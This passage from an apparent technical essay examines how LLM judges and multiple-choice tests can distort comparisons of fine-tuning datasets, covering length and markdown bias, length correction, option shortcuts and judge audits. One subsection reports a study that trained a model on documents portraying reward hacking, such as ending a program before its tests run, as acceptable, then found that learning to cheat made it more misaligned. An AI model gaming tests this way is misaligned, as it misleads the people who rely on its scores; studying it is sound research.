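| All 52,000 Alpaca examples | 72.4% | 12.4% | 15.2% |
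| The 1,000 Alpaca examples that GPT-3.5 rated highest | 67.7% | 16.5% | 15.8% |
| LIMA | 46.3% | 25.4% | 28.3% |

The student trained on the longest answers wrote an average of 225 tokens per answer, and the student trained on all of Alpaca wrote 86. Some of the long-answer student's advantage seems to be real, although a judge that rewards length would also favor it. LIMA's student wrote almost as much (212 tokens) but lost more often than it won. People who were told to ignore length preferred the long-answer student to the full-Alpaca student in 71.0% of 425 comparisons. The long-answer student scored slightly lower than the full-Alpaca student on MMLU (45.7% to 47.0%), so its gain was probably not in knowledge.

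### Judge scores against separate tests

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, combined 19 existing tests with known answers into separate scores for knowledge, instruction following and safety. They set these beside the scores from Arena-Hard, with GPT-4 as judge, for models built on Llama 3 8B:

| Training data | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Judge's score |
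|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu mix | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| Magpie | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie, then DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |

The judge ranks the first three in the exact reverse of their order on instruction following and on safety. Adding DPO to Magpie more than doubled the judge's score, while the knowledge score fell by 1.8 points. The training sets range from 200,000 to 450,000 examples, so this isn't a clean comparison of datasets. Still, someone who chose by the judge's score alone would have picked the dataset that came last on two of the three other measures.

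To find out what the judges responded to, Feuer and colleagues asked them for separate marks on style, correctness, completeness, safety and conciseness. Averaged over four judges, the correlation with the overall mark was 0.999 for style and 0.88 for correctness. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each judge gave all its own marks, and a judge that rates an answer highly overall may also raise the separate marks.

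Their editing experiment is better evidence. They edited all the answers from their highest-scoring model in one way at a time and had them judged again. Changing one important fact in each answer cut the score by 13%. Compressing the answers while keeping the facts cut it by 63%, and making the tone sarcastic cut it by 96%. People also dislike obnoxious answers, and compression may have removed useful explanation, but a penalty for brevity nearly five times the penalty for a serious factual error is hard to defend. GPT-4o-mini both compressed the answers and judged them, so self-preference should, if anything, have reduced the brevity penalty.

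### Length-controlled win rates

The best-known remedy for length bias is statistical. Dubois and colleagues fit a regression to the judge's verdicts and then remove the part that depends on length. Applied to two students, the chance that the judge prefers Student A's answer is

P(A preferred) = σ(model term + length term + question term)

where σ is the logistic function from the formula for self-preference. The three terms are:

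- model term = θ(A) − θ(B), the general advantage of one student over the other
- length term = φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of that difference)
- question term = [ψ(A) − ψ(B)] × difficulty of the question

The coefficient φ measures how strongly the verdicts follow length. The tanh function flattens at both ends, so going from 500 extra words to 1,000 adds little. After fitting the regression, the researcher sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted chances of winning over all questions. The result estimates what the win rate would be if the two students' answers were equally long.

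On AlpacaEval, this correction made the score much harder to manipulate. Prompting GPT-4 to be concise or detailed had moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%, but after the correction the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation with LMArena's ranking by human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the improvement could still be chance (p = 0.07).

Length is partly a result of what a dataset teaches. In causal inference it is called a mediator, because the dataset changes the length of the answers and the length changes the judge's verdict. Controlling for length therefore also removes any real improvement that comes through longer answers, such as an extra example or a warning that the shorter answer leaves out.

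Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, present evidence that much of the effect of length comes from the extra information in longer answers. When they tripled the length of GPT-4's answers by repeating the text, the judge rated the longer versions lower than the originals. The judge rated answers that GPT-4 had written to be detailed above its ordinary answers, and rated its concise answers lowest.

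The correction can overshoot. Suppose the model term is 0.2, φ is 0.6, the question term is zero, and Student A's answer is longer by one standard deviation. The length term is then 0.6 × tanh(1), or 0.46. The judge prefers Student A with probability σ(0.66), about 66%, and the length-controlled figure is σ(0.2), or 55%. If half of the length effect reflects useful information, the right figure is σ(0.43), about 61%, so the raw win rate is too high and the corrected one is too low. The regression can't separate the useful part of the length effect from the rest because it has no data on what the extra words contain.

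The length correction also needs questions on which the two students write answers of similar length. If Student A's answer is longer on nearly every question, the data contain few such comparisons, and the corrected win rate depends heavily on choosing the right formula. I would report it only alongside the raw win rate.

### Length and format bias in different judges

Judges also differ in what they like. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared nine judging strategies across five judges, and measured each judge's biases with pairs of answers that deserved a tie. In the style pairs, one answer used markdown, a simple markup for headings, bullets and bold type, and the other gave the same content in plain prose. In the length pairs, one answer was meant to be a padded version of the other. Each score is the share of verdicts for the markdown (or longer) answer minus the share for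 the other answer:

| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Position bias was at most 0.04, while formatting bias was up to nineteen times as large. Most researchers guard against position bias by swapping the order of the answers, but few take similar care over formatting.

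Two people looked at 30 of the style pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human figure is rough because one of the people was Soumik and the two agreed on only about half of the pairs. The judges' bias toward markdown was strongest on technical questions, and on mathematics Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose it every time.

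In the paper's corrected figures, three of the five judges favoured the longer answer, and with only 50 pairs the scores of the other two could be chance. These figures don't support one passage's claim that all the models prefer concise answers. In 16 pairs, the "padded" version was shorter than the original. The prompt also affected the results. When Soumik asked GPT-4o to reason step by step, its score rose from −0.04 to +0.26.

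None of the strategies reliably removed these biases. Step-by-step reasoning cut Claude's markdown score from 0.68 to 0.49. Combining it with scoring criteria and judging the answers in both orders raised Claude's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5%, but its markdown score was 0.73.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found much less length bias. For 21 judges, including leading models from early 2026, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 on MT-Bench. It was 0.0025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.0011 for Llama 3.3 70B, which both clearly favoured longer answers in Soumik's test.

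The two studies measured different things. MT-Bench's pairs are ordinary answers from different models, which differ in quality as well as length. If the longer answers were often worse, a judge's preference for length could offset its preference for quality and leave no correlation. The studies also used different prompts. A researcher can't predict from either result whether a particular judge will favor the longer or shorter answers from a particular pair of students, so the researcher has to measure this for each judge, with the prompt that the comparison will use.

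One way is to pad some of the students' own answers without adding information, and have the judge compare the two versions in both orders. About 200 pairs give a margin of error of at most 0.14 on Soumik's scale. Another way uses pairs that people have already labelled. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* defines

length bias = accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when the better answer is shorter

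as *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) does for judges that read images. A judge that is right 90% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second has a bias of +20 points towards length.

### Regrading in one style

A more direct check is to rewrite both students' answers in one style and grade them again:

1. Choose a rewriting model unrelated to the students, the teachers and the judge.
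2. Give it each answer separately, with the same instructions: plain paragraphs, a neutral tone, and every claim kept, including the wrong ones.
3. Have people check a sample for claims that the rewriting added, dropped or corrected.
4. Have the same judge grade the originals and the rewritten answers, and compare the two gaps between the students.

If the gap stays the same, the features that the rewriting removed can't explain it. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 student mathematics solutions that a judge had badly misgraded and rewrote them in a standard format. The judge still badly misgraded 88.9% of them, so untidy presentation was evidently not the main problem.

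A gap that shrinks is harder to interpret. The rewriting may have removed a style that the judge overrated, but it may also have corrected Student B's mistakes or dropped useful details from Student A's answers. As a control, the same model can paraphrase every answer in its original style. Li and colleagues' rewriting experiment on preference leakage did not include this control. If the paraphrase shrinks the gap just as much, the change in style does not explain the reduction.

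*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes a stricter way to rewrite short answers. A model rewrites two answers in the same style and tags the substance of each, and a second set of questions checks that everything outside the tags is identical. This works well for verdicts on whether a statement is true. The substance of a long piece of advice can't be tagged separately in this way, so people still have to compare the versions.

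Rewriting can also create a new bias. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), a study of judges that rate research ideas, reports that a remedy based on injecting style raised the measured style bias from 0.566 to 0.999, and treats this as over-correction.

### Comparing answers of similar length

The other direct check leaves the wording unchanged and compares only answers of similar length. Zhao and colleagues tried two versions of it, comparing a student trained on Alpaca's longest answers with one trained on all of Alpaca. In the first, they prevented the full-Alpaca student from ending an answer before 150 tokens, which brought both students' answers to about 200 tokens on average. With ties counted as half a win, the long-answer student's win rate fell only from 79% to 74%. But a model forced to continue past the point where it would have stopped will probably add filler, so this version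 is unfair to the full-Alpaca student.

In the second version, with Mistral-7B as the base model, the full-Alpaca student was asked for a set number of paragraphs. Its answers then averaged 197 tokens, compared with 184 for the long-answer student. The long-answer student's win rate fell from 85% to 67%, so much of its original lead depended on the difference in length, but a substantial lead remained.

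Hu and colleagues match the lengths of individual answers instead of average lengths. Their test has reference answers of several lengths for each question, and the judge compares a model's answer with the reference in the same length band. The measured improvement from DPO was smaller on this test than on the ordinary AlpacaEval, where the DPO models' longer answers had inflated it.

With two students and a fixed set of answers, the simplest version is to sort the questions by length. Suppose Student A's overall win rate is 59% on 500 questions, as in the running example, and that it breaks down like this:

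| Student A's answer is | Questions | Student A's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| more than 10% longer | 300 | 65% |
| within 10% of B's length | 120 | 52.5% |
| more than 10% shorter | 80 | 46% |

The pattern suggests, but doesn't prove, that length accounts for much of the lead. Student A may write more on subjects where it performs best, and the questions that both students answer at equal length may be unusual, such as requests for a single fact. The matched group is also small, with a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so 52.5% is compatible with both the experts' 55% and no gain.

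Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 385 matched pairs, or about 1,600 questions if answers matched at the same rate. Sampling several answers per question from each student and pairing those closest in length would reduce the number of questions needed, but answers picked for their length may not be typical of the student.

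## What multiple-choice accuracy can and cannot settle

All the distortions described so far need a judge, and a multiple-choice test has none. The argument for using one to check a judged gain has three premises:

1. The test's authors fix the answer key before either student answers.
2. A short program compares each choice with the key, so scoring needs no judge.
3. Without a judge, there is no judge to favour one dataset.

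*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (Raimondi, Pivi et al., 2026) makes this case for its 1,500 graduate-level mathematics questions and calls the resulting evaluation "objective, reproducible, and bias-free".

Multiple-choice scoring is impartial because two student models that choose the same options get the same score. But a difference in scores is a fair measure of the gain only if the test covers what the datasets teach and both models are equally good at turning what they know into correct answers.

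The earlier equation for judged scores has a close counterpart here:

accuracy(A) − accuracy(B) = difference in tested knowledge + format effect(A) − format effect(B)

The format effect is how much a student's score rises or falls because of the way the test asks its questions. It cancels out when two students are compared if it is the same for both, but a fine-tuning dataset can change it.

### Two ways to read a choice

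In the first scoring method, the model sees the question with lettered options and writes a letter, which a program reads. In *ActuBench*, a test built from actuarial exam topics, Schmidt (2026) tells each model to reply with only the letter and counts a reply with no readable letter as wrong. Suppose both students know 60% of the answers, but Student A gives a readable letter 99% of the time and Student B, trained on flowing prose, only 90%. Ignoring guesses, Student A scores 59.4% and Student B 54%, although they know the same amount. Each student's score should therefore appear with its share of unreadable replies.

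In the second method, the model writes nothing. A program calculates how likely the model would be to continue the question with the text of each option, and counts the likeliest option as its choice. The log-probability of an option is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and nearly every extra token lowers the sum. Long options therefore start at a disadvantage, and a common remedy is to divide by length:

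score(option) = log P(option | question) / length of the option

Length can be measured in characters or tokens. Suppose a question asks what plants take in to make sugar. The right option, "carbon dioxide from the air", has a log-probability of −6, and a wrong one, "oxygen", has −3. Without normalisation, the program records "oxygen" as the model's answer. Dividing each log-probability by the option's number of characters (27 and 6) gives −0.22 and −0.50, so the same model now gets the question right.

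The choice of formula can also change the gap between two models. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) compared a small English model with a small Spanish one on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The English model led by 5.3 points with raw log-probabilities, 5.9 after dividing by the number of characters, and 8.0 after dividing by the number of tokens. With a fourth formula, which subtracts the option's log-probability without the question, the lead was 4.4. When both models wrote their own answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%. A researcher who tries several formulas and reports the best result can easily produce a gain of a few points.

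### Correcting for guesses

A model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right by chance. If a student knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly among m options on the rest, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / m

and solving for k gives

k = (accuracy − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

An accuracy of 40% corresponds to k = 20% with four options and 33% with ten. This is the earlier correction for judge error, applied to a test that passes every known answer and 1/m of the unknown ones. The correction again widens the gap between two students by a factor of m / (m − 1) without reversing it, so a 3-point lead on four-option questions becomes 4 points.

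The formula fails when guesses aren't blind. Suppose both students know 30% of the answers. On the rest, Student A guesses among all four options and scores 47.5% overall, while Student B has learned to rule out one wrong option and scores 53.3%. The corrected figures are 30% and 37.8%, so the correction widens Student B's lead even though both students fully know the same share of answers. Student B deserves some credit if it rules out options because it half knows the subject, but not if it has only learned how exam writers phrase wrong answers.

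### Letter and position habits

Language models often favour a particular letter, whatever option it stands for. Fine-tuning can plausibly strengthen this bias, for example if a dataset includes quiz questions whose first option is usually right. Suppose a fine-tuned model can answer half the questions correctly and picks A on the rest. If A is correct on 25% of the rest, the model scores 62.5%, the same as if it had guessed at random on them. If A is correct on 35%, it scores 67.5%.

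Schmidt shuffles the options of every question and saves the order shown to each model. Shuffling removes any systematic advantage from favouring one letter, but a student that favours one can still miss questions it could otherwise answer correctly. A researcher can check for this by asking each question several times, with the correct option in each position once. A student that can answer the question should choose the correct option wherever it appears.

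### Same knowledge, different wording

Janeiro and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that an impartial test can separate models with equivalent knowledge. They trained English-only and Spanish-only models from scratch, with one, three and eight billion parameters. The Spanish training text was machine-translated from the English, so models in either language could learn the same facts. When each model took MMLU in its own language, the English models led by 2.7, 3.8 and 3.4 points at the three sizes, respectively.

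That comparison doesn't separate the effect of wording from the effect of language, so the researchers also trained a one-billion-parameter English model on text translated from English to Spanish and back. The text came from the same documents used to train the ordinary English model, but the wording was slightly different. On the original English tests, the ordinary model scored 2.3 points higher on ARC-Easy and 4.4 points higher on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a passage.

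Their remedy, ParaEval, gives every option several wordings and keeps the best:

score(option) = highest log P(wording | question) among all wordings of the option

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote five alternative wordings for each answer option, including the wrong ones. With ParaEval, the lead on ARC-Easy shrank to 0.1 points, and the back-translated model led by 1.3 points on HellaSwag. The gaps between English and Spanish on MMLU fell to about half a point at all three sizes. The models tended to prefer simple, familiar phrases, such as "speed of movement" over "the rate of the motion".

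Rewording only the correct option and keeping its most likely version raised the smallest English model's accuracy on ARC-Easy by about 8 points. Janeiro and colleagues take this as a sign that many errors are mismatches of phrasing. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because giving the correct option six chances and the others one would raise accuracy even if the model were guessing. When every option was reworded, which is a fairer comparison, the same model's accuracy fell slightly, from 72.3% to 70.5%. The case for ParaEval rests on the gaps it closes, and it can't show that standard scores understate models' knowledge.

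The paper's phrase "identical knowledge" slightly overstates the case, because translation can also lose facts. But if lost facts had caused most of the gap, rewording the options would probably not have closed it.

These were pre-trained models, and two students fine-tuned from the same base model will usually differ less in the probability they assign to particular wordings. But the gains researchers hope to measure are also small, so a two-point lead on a test scored by likelihood could come entirely from training on a dataset whose phrasing resembles the test's.

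A fixed answer key can cause the same problem in tests that aren't multiple-choice. On TriviaQA, which gives credit only for an exact match with an accepted answer, the three-billion-parameter English model led the Spanish one by 8.9 points. Adding more accepted answers cut the lead to 6.6 points. When a panel of Claude, Gemini and GPT models judged the answers instead, all the TriviaQA gaps were below 2 points, and these judgments were probably fairer than the exact-match scores.

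### Options that give the answer away

A model can do well on some tests without reading the questions. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to pick the correct option from the options alone, and tested it on questions that it hadn't trained on:

| Test | Random guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|
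| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |

Wrong options written by a model seem to make this easier. The classifier reached 61% on a recreation of MMLU in which a model wrote the questions and all the options. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra options that increased the number per question from four to ten in MMLU-Pro.

Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 23% to 41% when it saw only the answer options. Training data can therefore teach a model to guess answers from the options, and a dataset full of exam questions might do so by accident. A model that can use this shortcut doesn't necessarily use it when it also sees the question. A simple check is to give both students the options without the questions. If one does clearly better, its lead on the full test may come from the shortcut rather than from knowledge.

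### When the teacher writes the test

The first premise requires only that the key be written before the students answer, whoever wrote it. In ActuBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the questions, correct answers and wrong options, and OpenAI's o3 checked them. Both models were also among the 50 tested.

Suppose Teacher A wrote both dataset A and the test, including its answer key. Student A may have learned Teacher A's mistakes, which will count as correct under that key. If the key is wrong on 4% of the questions in ways that Student A has picked up, Student A gains up to 4 points, and Student B's correct answers to those questions are marked wrong. This resembles preference leakage, but swapping the judge isn't an option because multiple-choice scoring doesn't use one.

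An independent checker helps, but the answer key can still contain errors. In ActuBench, o3 flagged about three in five drafts. Claude had one chance to repair each flagged draft, and about 15% still failed and stayed in the pool with a warning. ActuBench then kept the 100 of its 200 multiple-choice questions on which the tested models did worst. On the hardest of these, the models averaged 7.8%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. An expert would have to read the question to tell whether it has a very tempting wrong option or an incorrect answer key.

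Professors wrote all the questions in CompMath-MCQ, which greatly reduces this risk. Raimondi and colleagues also had eight models answer the questions and manually reviewed those with suspicious patterns of error. This procedure can find a wrong answer in the key if most models disagree with it, but not if the models make the same error.

### Training data that teach the test

Practice with the format can raise a score without adding knowledge of the subject. The Flan V2 student, which led on MMLU in the previous section, may have learned more than the others, but it also had far more practice giving brief answers to set tasks. Janeiro and colleagues found that their smaller models missed some multiple-choice questions that they had answered correctly in their own words. The researchers then began showing every model five worked examples before each test.

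Worked examples are an easy way to compare two students' knowledge more fairly. A stronger remedy is to first give both students the same short training on questions in the test's format, taken from outside the test. However, this extra training changes the students, so the result no longer describes the models that users would get. Neither remedy helps if a dataset contains the test questions, so researchers need to search both datasets for them first.

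Multiple-choice accuracy does not measure gains in writing. If dataset A teaches a student model to explain a diagnosis in words that a patient can follow, that student and the one trained on dataset B will still choose the same letter when the test asks for the name of the disease. Their equal scores are not evidence against the gain in writing that a judge reported.

### Disagreement in the Alpaca selection study

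An early study of data selection shows how little one reference measure can settle. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, picked about 5% of the Alpaca data with a measure of how little an instruction helps a model predict its answer:

difficulty = prediction loss with the instruction / prediction loss without it

They kept examples with high values, excluding those above 1, where the instruction seemed not to match the answer at all. They then compared students trained on the selection with students trained on all of Alpaca. GPT-4 judged both against text-davinci-003:

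| Base model | Training data | Judged win rate | ARC | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | All of Alpaca | 26.5% | 42.7% | 41.7% |
| LLaMA 7B | Selected 5% | 34.7% | 53.9% | 36.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | All of Alpaca | 27.8% | 54.4% | 47.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | Selected 5% | 36.8% | 57.9% | 44.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | All of Alpaca | 35.0% | 57.6% | 54.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | Selected 5% | 46.8% | 62.4% | 55.7% |

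For the original LLaMA, a researcher who checked the judge against ARC would have confirmed the gain, since accuracy rose 11.3 points, while one who used MMLU would have rejected it, since accuracy fell 5.2 points. Both tests use fixed answer keys instead of a judge. Averaging doesn't resolve the conflict, because the average of the study's four multiple-choice tests rose from 50.2% to 52.1% despite the fall on MMLU.

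That rise on ARC is suspicious because the LLaMA 7B baseline was the official Alpaca model, which may have differed in more than its data, and ARC rose by only 3.6 points in the Llama 2 7B rerun. The fall on MMLU also shrank to 2.8 points in that rerun and became a small rise with the 13-billion-parameter model. Differences of that size could be partly due to chance variation between training runs. The amount of data also differed by a factor of twenty in every comparison, so none of the three measures isolates the quality of the examples.

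Three people compared the original students' answers to 100 instructions, and by majority vote the selected data won 49, tied 25 and lost 26. This agrees with the judge's preference and suggests that the judged gain wasn't only an artefact. The selected examples also lean heavily towards writing. Their most common requests include "write story", "generate story" and "explain concept", while the examples with the lowest difficulty mostly ask for edits to a sentence. It would be unsurprising if training on the selected examples improved a model's writing more than its exam results. If so, the judge's results and the MMLU scores could both be accurate because they measure different abilities, though this doesn't explain why ARC rose.

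### Free answers matched to a key

Chandak and colleagues recommend keeping the reference answer but removing the multiple-choice options. In this method, called answer matching, the student sees only the question and writes an answer. This brings back a kind of judge, but one with a much narrower task. A second model receives the question, the student's answer and the reference answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing.

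They first tested the method on difficult mathematics problems, where a program can check free answers exactly. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

| Way of grading Qwen2.5-7B | Agreement with the exact check |
|---|---|
| Likelihood of each option, options not shown | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judging each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
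| DeepSeek V3 as judge, no reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B matching answers to the key | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 matching answers to the key | 0.98 |

A 1.7-billion-parameter matcher did much better than a 671-billion-parameter judge that had no reference answer. In 85% of its errors, ordinary multiple choice gave credit for problems that the model couldn't solve on its own.

The pattern held for questions with answers in words. People graded four leading models' free answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate science questions. Recent small matchers agreed with these graders almost as well as the graders agreed with one another. Switching from multiple choice to free answers can also change which model looks better. On MMLU-Pro, a Llama model fine-tuned on the outputs of DeepSeek R1 was among the models that fell considerably in the ranking when the options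 were removed. A student trained on a teacher's answers can evidently look stronger on a multiple-choice test than when it has to produce an answer.

Answer matching needs questions with one correct answer that doesn't depend on the options, so it doesn't work for summaries, translations or advice. Filtering for such questions removed more than half of them and left a larger share about science and technology. Chandak and colleagues saw no sign that matchers favoured their own answers, but they didn't test vague answers or answers that list several possibilities. This matters when comparing datasets. If dataset B teaches long, hedged replies, Student B may mention the right answer among three others, and a lenient matcher may mark the reply correct. Having people check a sample of matches from each student would reveal this error.

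### Removing the options from an actuarial exam

ActuBench reports a similar difference between multiple-choice and free-answer scores. The best multiple-choice score was 98%, but the best free-answer score, given by a judge that compared answers with the key, was 87%. Without the options, several leading models scored 10 to 15 points lower, while some smaller models scored 10 to 20 points higher. Schmidt concludes that the options inflate the top scores.

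The effect may well be real, but the experiment can't isolate it because the two formats used different questions. All 100 free-answer questions were calculations, compared with 46 of the 100 multiple-choice ones. The multiple-choice questions were also the half that was hardest for the tested models, while the free-answer questions were not selected this way. That difference alone could explain why weaker models did better without options. Schmidt suggests another reason, which is that the judge accepted small numerical differences, whereas a multiple-choice answer had to match the exact letter.

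Chandak and colleagues used the better design of asking the same questions with and without answer options. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell by more than 20 points without the options. When two students are compared, the difference between their drops shows how much the options affected the gap between them. If Student A drops from 60% to 45% and Student B from 58% to 50%, Student A's 2-point lead with the options becomes a 5-point lead for Student B without them.

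### Do pairwise preferences recover accuracy?

The evidence so far might suggest that judged comparisons and keyed tests measure unrelated things. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, found otherwise. They turned five tests with known answers into free-answer questions and showed a judge pairs of answers without the key. The judge, usually OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, said which answer it was more confident was correct. They then estimated each model's strength θ with the Bradley–Terry formula:

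P(model i preferred to model j) = 1 / (1 + e^(θj − θi))

On four of the five tests, the resulting ranking differed from the accuracy ranking in only 6% to 9% of model pairs. On the fifth, a set of short factual questions called SimpleQA, the judge itself was right on only 4.9% of questions. The rankings disagreed on 20% of pairs there, but marking each answer right or wrong separately gave a ranking that disagreed on 38.2%. Correcting for length, formatting and the judge's preference for models from its own family barely changed the rankings.

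This is good evidence that judges can rank models by correctness, and a reason not to dismiss every judged result. It is much weaker evidence about two students from one base model. Remeli and Hardt ranked between 10 and 27 models that varied greatly in size and ability, and removed models until every remaining pair differed by at least one percentage point. Restoring the removed models on one test had only a limited effect on overall agreement, but most pairs in such a list are far apart. On MMLU-Pro, with 12 models, a 6% disagreement means that 4 of the 66 pairs were ranked wrongly, and a comparison of datasets may consist of a single pair like those 4.

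*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) argues that critics measure judges mainly by their inconsistency on close pairs, where errors hardly affect a long ranking, while the ranking's accuracy depends on pairs that are far apart. The paper supports this with a simulation and two collections of texts rated by people. With only two students, however, there is only one pair, so if it is close, errors on it affect the whole ranking. The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't correct for the judge's bias, since with one pair it only converts the win rate to another scale. A win rate of 59% becomes a difference in strength of 0.36 whether or not the judge is biased.

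Another experiment by Remeli and Hardt shows where bias can enter. In about 58% of their comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't decide the winner. In these pairs, the judge tended to reject answers that kept repeating themselves after the final answer. Adding repetition to one answer cut its chance of winning from 65% to 29%. When exactly one answer was right, repetition had no clear effect. Fine-tuning can quickly teach a student to stop after its final answer. That could win it many more comparisons without it answering more questions correctly, although readers would also find its answers better.

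Questions with an answer key can also test the judge directly. Suppose that, of 500 such questions, only Student A is right on 70 and only Student B is right on 50. If the judge picks the right answer on 63 of those 70 but only 35 of those 50, its accuracy is 90% when Student A is right and 70% when Student B is right. This gap shows differential judge error without any new human labels. But equal rates wouldn't rule out a style bias, because such a bias may appear only when both answers are right or both are wrong.

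### Datasets meant to change beliefs or conduct

Some datasets are meant to change what a model believes or how it behaves. On a test for such a dataset, the answer marked correct is the one the dataset was supposed to teach, which may be false.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents, written by Claude models, that present reward hacking as acceptable. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, for example by ending a program before its tests can run. The documents describe it as a useful way for developers to find such flaws.

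The researchers scored two of their tests of belief with an answer key. One had 39 two-option questions, and in the other the model had to say which of two accounts was real, an invented one or a true one. Claude judges scored six more tests, which used open questions, practical tasks and attempts to argue the model out of its new belief. GPT-4o scored the remaining three, which covered the model's opinion of reward hacking and of its own hacked solutions. On all eleven tests, the documents had moved the model in the intended direction.

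The agreement makes it hard to argue that the judges produced the whole effect, and GPT-4o's verdicts are useful because most of the other judges came from the family that wrote the documents. But the agreement doesn't show that any judged score is the right size. Jose and Stastny treat it as a consistency check, "not as a validation of the judges". The keyed tests were also small. The second used a single pair of accounts, shown 20 times in random order, which is much less informative than 20 separate questions. And a model could pass both by recognising claims from its training documents, so the keyed and judged tests may share a weakness.

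Later training exposed that weakness, when the researchers used reinforcement learning on programming tasks that the model could cheat on. Learning to cheat made the model behave badly elsewhere, which should not have happened if it had really come to see reward hacking as harmless. On a scale where higher scores mean more misaligned behaviour, the four runs that started from the document-trained model scored between 0.37 and 0.55. Five runs without the documents, which also learned to cheat, scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge, but if it favoured students of Claude, that would presumably have lowered the document-trained model's scores.

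The same method worked when the belief was new to the model. A second set of documents linked reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, and the model trained on them appealed to consequences more often after it learned to cheat. Both sets of documents made the model appear to hold the intended belief, and the difference between the two sets showed only after the further training.

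## Audits that change the judge and keep the answers

A multiple-choice test can't measure a gain in writing or advice, so a researcher has to test the judge instead. The simplest way is to save the students' answers and have other judges grade them. Because the answers stay the same, any change in the measured gap must come from the judging.

### The procedure

1. Save every answer from both students, together with the question and the settings that produced it.
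2. Remove model names and anything else that identifies the source, and give each answer a random code.
3. Have three judges grade the same answers with the same instructions: one related to Teacher A, one related to Teacher B, and one neutral judge.
4. In pairwise comparisons, show each pair in both orders.
5. For each judge, subtract Student B's score from Student A's, and compare these gaps instead of the raw scores.

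The judges' raw replies are worth saving too. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues had two judges debate their verdicts, and accuracy rose by up to 32 points. But their program counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A, and they hadn't kept the replies, so they couldn't tell how much of the rise came from the debate.

Showing the judge each pair in both orders protects against position bias, and the share of verdicts that reverse can show whether that bias is present. Suppose a judge picks a particular answer in each pair with probability p each time, regardless of order. The two verdicts then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. In *Who Judges Matters*, Gemma's verdicts reversed on 78.8% of pairs, which is more than ordinary indecision can explain. A judge that picked the first answer 88% of the time, whatever it contained, would produce about that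 figure.

Counting a pair as a tie when the verdict reverses with the answer order cancels the position bias, but it also hides any other preference on that pair. *Who Judges Matters* found an average family bonus of 6.7 points over all pairs and 21.1 points over the pairs where the order made no difference. The second figure isn't a corrected estimate, because those pairs are a selected group with more verdicts from the steadier judges. But a judge that mostly follows position will produce small gaps in every comparison, which a researcher could mistake for neutrality.

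*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, uses several of these precautions. The researchers hide each solution's source from the judge, GPT-5.4-mini. On one part of the benchmark, they also ran the judge three times, added five other judges, and compared the verdicts with human grades.

### The interaction between judge and dataset

Suppose Judge 1 comes from Teacher A's developer and Judge 2 from Teacher B's. Each marks both students' answers to 500 questions right or wrong:

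| | Student A | Student B | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 72% | 64% | +8 |
| Judge 2 | 58% | 60% | −2 |

The interaction is the gap under Judge 1 minus the gap under Judge 2:

interaction = 8 − (−2) = 10 points

Judge 1 scores Student A 14 points higher than Judge 2 does. It also scores Student B 4 points higher, so 4 of the 14 points are general leniency. Subtracting the second gap from the first removes that leniency and leaves 10 points, just as the double-difference measure removes leniency from self-grading.

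Like the preference leakage score, the interaction shows how much the judges disagree but not which of them is right. Averaging the two gaps doesn't settle the matter either. If G is the true gain, and b₁ and b₂ are the two judges' total biases towards Student A, the average is G + (b₁ + b₂)/2, which equals the true gain only if the biases are equal and opposite. Here the average is +3, but all of these cases would produce gaps of +8 and −2:

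| True gain | Judge 1's bias towards A | Judge 2's bias towards A |
|---|---|---|
| +8 | 0 | −10 |
| +3 | +5 | −5 |
| −2 | +10 | 0 |
| −1 | +9 | −1 |

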